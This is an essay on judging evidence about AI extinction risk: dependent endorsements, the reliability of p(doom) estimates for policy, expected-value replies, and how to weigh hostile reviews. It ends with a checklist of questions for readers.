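*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has 29 endorsements, but MIRI lost track of how many people it had approached, so readers can't tell what share of them agreed. Soares's recollection of the replies from national security professionals is more useful because it includes people who didn't give strong praise. Open letters, like book covers, don't show how many people declined. A survey with a low response rate may also be unrepresentative, but its organisers at least report how many people didn't answer.

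### When several endorsers count as one

Even a complete list can make the evidence look stronger than it is if the endorsers rely on one another. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Once an outsider knows the guru's opinion, hearing it from a thousand followers adds no evidence. The same is true of a rumour that everyone heard from one person.

Goldman proves the point with likelihood ratios. Let *X* and *Y* stand for endorsements by two people. The ratio for both endorsements together is

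[P(*X* if sound) / P(*X* if unsound)] × [P(*Y* if sound, given *X*) / P(*Y* if unsound, given *X*)]

The second part measures what *Y* adds once the reader knows about *X*. Suppose the cautious economist has already endorsed the book, and then a colleague endorses it too.

| How the colleague decides | Chance of endorsing if sound | Chance if unsound | Combined ratio | Reader reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
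| Judges the book separately | 10% | 4% | 6.25 | 73% |
| Trusts the economist but checks the argument | 50% | 40% | 3.1 | 57% |
| Usually follows the economist, sound or not | 80% | 80% | 2.5 | 52% |
| Always follows the economist | 100% | 100% | 2.5 | 52% |

A colleague who follows the economist 80% of the time, whether the economist is right or wrong, adds no more evidence than one who always does. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". To add anything, the colleague must be more likely to agree with the economist when the economist is right than when the economist is wrong. That can happen if the colleague has separate evidence, or if the colleague hears the economist's reasons, looks for flaws the economist missed and finds none.

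In *When experts disagree*, Coady agrees that counting experts is often a bad way to choose between them, but he argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that its proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Followers can be informative. If people with good judgement could have followed any of several gurus and most chose the same one, their choice is evidence that this guru is reliable, even if they now repeat everything the guru says. But an outsider who already knew how reliable the guru was would learn nothing more from the followers.

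Many people who worry about superintelligence learned the argument from Yudkowsky or Bostrom, directly or through others. Endorsers who found it convincing but couldn't test it are partly repeating the same sources. Paul Christiano's concern is more independent, because he rejected part of Yudkowsky's argument and still saw a substantial risk of an AI takeover. Sceptics may also influence one another, so a hundred superforecasters who often discuss forecasts together don't provide a hundred separate judgements.

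Goldman thinks it's a mistake to simply side with the larger group when experts are divided. A smaller group can provide better evidence if its members are more reliable and reached their conclusions more independently. His example is that creationists wouldn't become more credible than evolutionary biologists by outnumbering them.

### Should governments use these probabilities?

A reader can change their mind privately on weak evidence, but a government that acts on an estimate burdens other people. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that estimates of extinction risk from AI are not good enough for governments to act on. They start from the principle that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A policymaker who relies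 on a probability must therefore be able to explain where it came from.

Most risk estimates come from past cases, but no past event is similar enough to the creation of superintelligence to base an estimate on. The Industrial Revolution and the extinction of animals provide little evidence about whether people would lose control of superintelligence. An estimate can also come from a reliable theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that relates small impacts to large ones. They have no comparable theory of how AI and governments will develop.

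That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the XPT, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Three quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't show whom to trust, because someone who predicts elections well may know nothing about AI. They also argue that exaggerating small risks barely affects a forecaster's score. Suppose two forecasters both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%. That forecaster will greatly exaggerate one-in-a-million risks, yet telling the two apart by their scores would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring method and about a trillion with another. Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. By the same formula, the first method would need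 roughly 10,000 forecasts to detect a forecaster who never went below 10%, which is still far more than most people ever make.

They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because selection affects AI researchers and forecasters as well as safety specialists. They conclude that governments should not use the numbers to justify restricting AI development, and should prefer policies that would help even if the risk is negligible.

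The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* adds that no outcome could settle a disagreement between someone who says 95% and someone who says 50%. That goes too far if both estimates assume that people build superintelligence. Survival would be ten times as likely on the second estimate (50% against 5%), so surviving would be strong evidence against the first. But nobody would have this evidence until after people had taken the risk of building superintelligence.

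### "You have to guess anyway"

The most common reply is that any decision about a risk implies a guess at its probability. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a safety measure would reduce the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. If the chance without the measure is *p*, the measure saves *p* × $1 trillion on average. It is worthwhile at a cost of $1 billion if *p* is above 0.1%, and at a cost of $100 billion if *p* is above 10%. A government that rejects the $1 billion measure purely because of its cost is acting as if the risk were below 0.1%, even if it never estimates the risk.

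In this example, rough estimates are enough to justify the $1 billion measure but not the $100 billion one. The XPT's superforecasters and AI experts disagreed, but both of their medians (0.38% and 3%) lead to these same conclusions.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the other quantities are just as uncertain, and that a policy meant to reduce the risk might increase it. They fear, for example, that limiting powerful AI to a few companies would leave society dependent on defences that could all fail at once. They favour measures that should help whatever happens, such as incident reporting and legal protection for whistleblowers. Cosmos likewise points out that governments prepare for pandemics without agreeing on the probability of the next one.

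In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, forecasters who expect very fast progress reply that great uncertainty doesn't justify acting as if we were certain of safety. They compare the dispute with one in early March 2020, when some people extrapolated the growth of COVID-19 and others doubted such models because the world usually changes slowly. Waiting for firmer evidence was a mistake in that case, though one example can't show how often early alarms are right. They also point out that Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to address harms that nobody can model precisely either, such as the erosion of social trust.

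This is a fair criticism of any rule that ignores risks without a reliable probability. As one reader commented on the 2024 essay, uncertainty also counts against confident claims that restrictions would make the danger worse. But Narayanan and Kapoor ask more of one side because they think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but want a stronger justification when a restriction falls on people who haven't caused the harm or when a less restrictive alternative exists. The two sides agree on many less burdensome measures, including transparency requirements. They mainly disagree about burdensome restrictions, for which the exact size of the risk matters most.

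Some people try to avoid the problem by arguing that even a tiny probability of catastrophe justifies action. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that a 1% chance that the next decade brings technology humanity might not survive is enough to justify urgent investigation and precautions. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, quoted in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, similarly argues that if one credible model implies extremely high stakes, it hardly matters that most others don't, unless an equally extreme possibility on the other side cancels it out. That exception matters for policy, because a drastic restriction might also have a small chance of causing a disaster. The argument therefore supports research on the subject better than it supports any particular law. It also requires someone to judge that the risk is at least 1%, the kind of estimate that Narayanan and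 Kapoor distrust.

Even if these objections make a researcher's estimate of 10% a poor measurement of the danger, it is still good evidence of the researcher's opinion. Many such estimates are enough to refute the belief that no expert is worried. Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* compares Yoshua Bengio's 20% to the statement that climatologists believe in global warming. A listener can learn from either that knowledgeable people have found some arguments convincing and that those arguments would be worth reading, though neither is itself an argument.

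Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the numbers can signal concern, but doubt they do it well. They mention Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was *only* 15%. They think the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement communicates the concern more honestly, although they strongly disagree with it.

### Dismissals need the same scrutiny

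A hostile review is evidence against a book only if the reviewer is less likely to attack a sound book than an unsound one. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a book is sound. If a critic who dislikes the whole subject would attack 80% of sound books about it and 95% of unsound ones, the critic's attack should lower that estimate only to about 27%. If a sympathetic reviewer would attack 20% of sound books and 60% of unsound ones, an attack should lower it to about 13%. Clara Collier's criticism of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* therefore deserves extra attention, because she is worried about superintelligence herself. Her review criticises the book's argument, so it is not evidence that AI is safe. Complaints about the prose should barely change the estimate, because they are about equally likely whether or not the book is sound.

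Published dismissals are a selected sample too, since editors choose the reviewers and may prefer a lively attack. Many experts who think the danger is negligible probably never write about it, and nobody counts them, just as nobody counts refusals to endorse a book.

Some dismissals also depend on predictions that readers can check later. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, published in February 2025, 42% of the specialists agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was too far away to be worth worrying about, and only 27% thought existing machine learning methods could produce it. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research. AI's mathematical results in 2026 make the claim that AGI is too far away much harder to defend, although they don't meet the survey's definition because mathematics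 is only one part of such research. Sceptics who relied mainly on that claim should now be less confident, while those who relied on the difficulty of killing everyone have less reason to change their minds.

### Questions to ask

A reader can put these questions to a survey headline, a signature, an endorsement or a dismissal:

- What exactly did the person agree to, and could someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely have agreed to it too?
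- If there is a number, which outcome, date and assumptions does it refer to?
- How many people did the organisers ask, and what is known about those who didn't answer?
- How likely would this person have been to say the same thing if the claim were false?
- Did the people on the list reach their views separately, or did most of them rely on the same few authors?
- Which part of the claim does the person know more about than other educated people?
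- What could the person gain or lose by saying it?
- Would the same evidence seem convincing if it supported the opposite conclusion?
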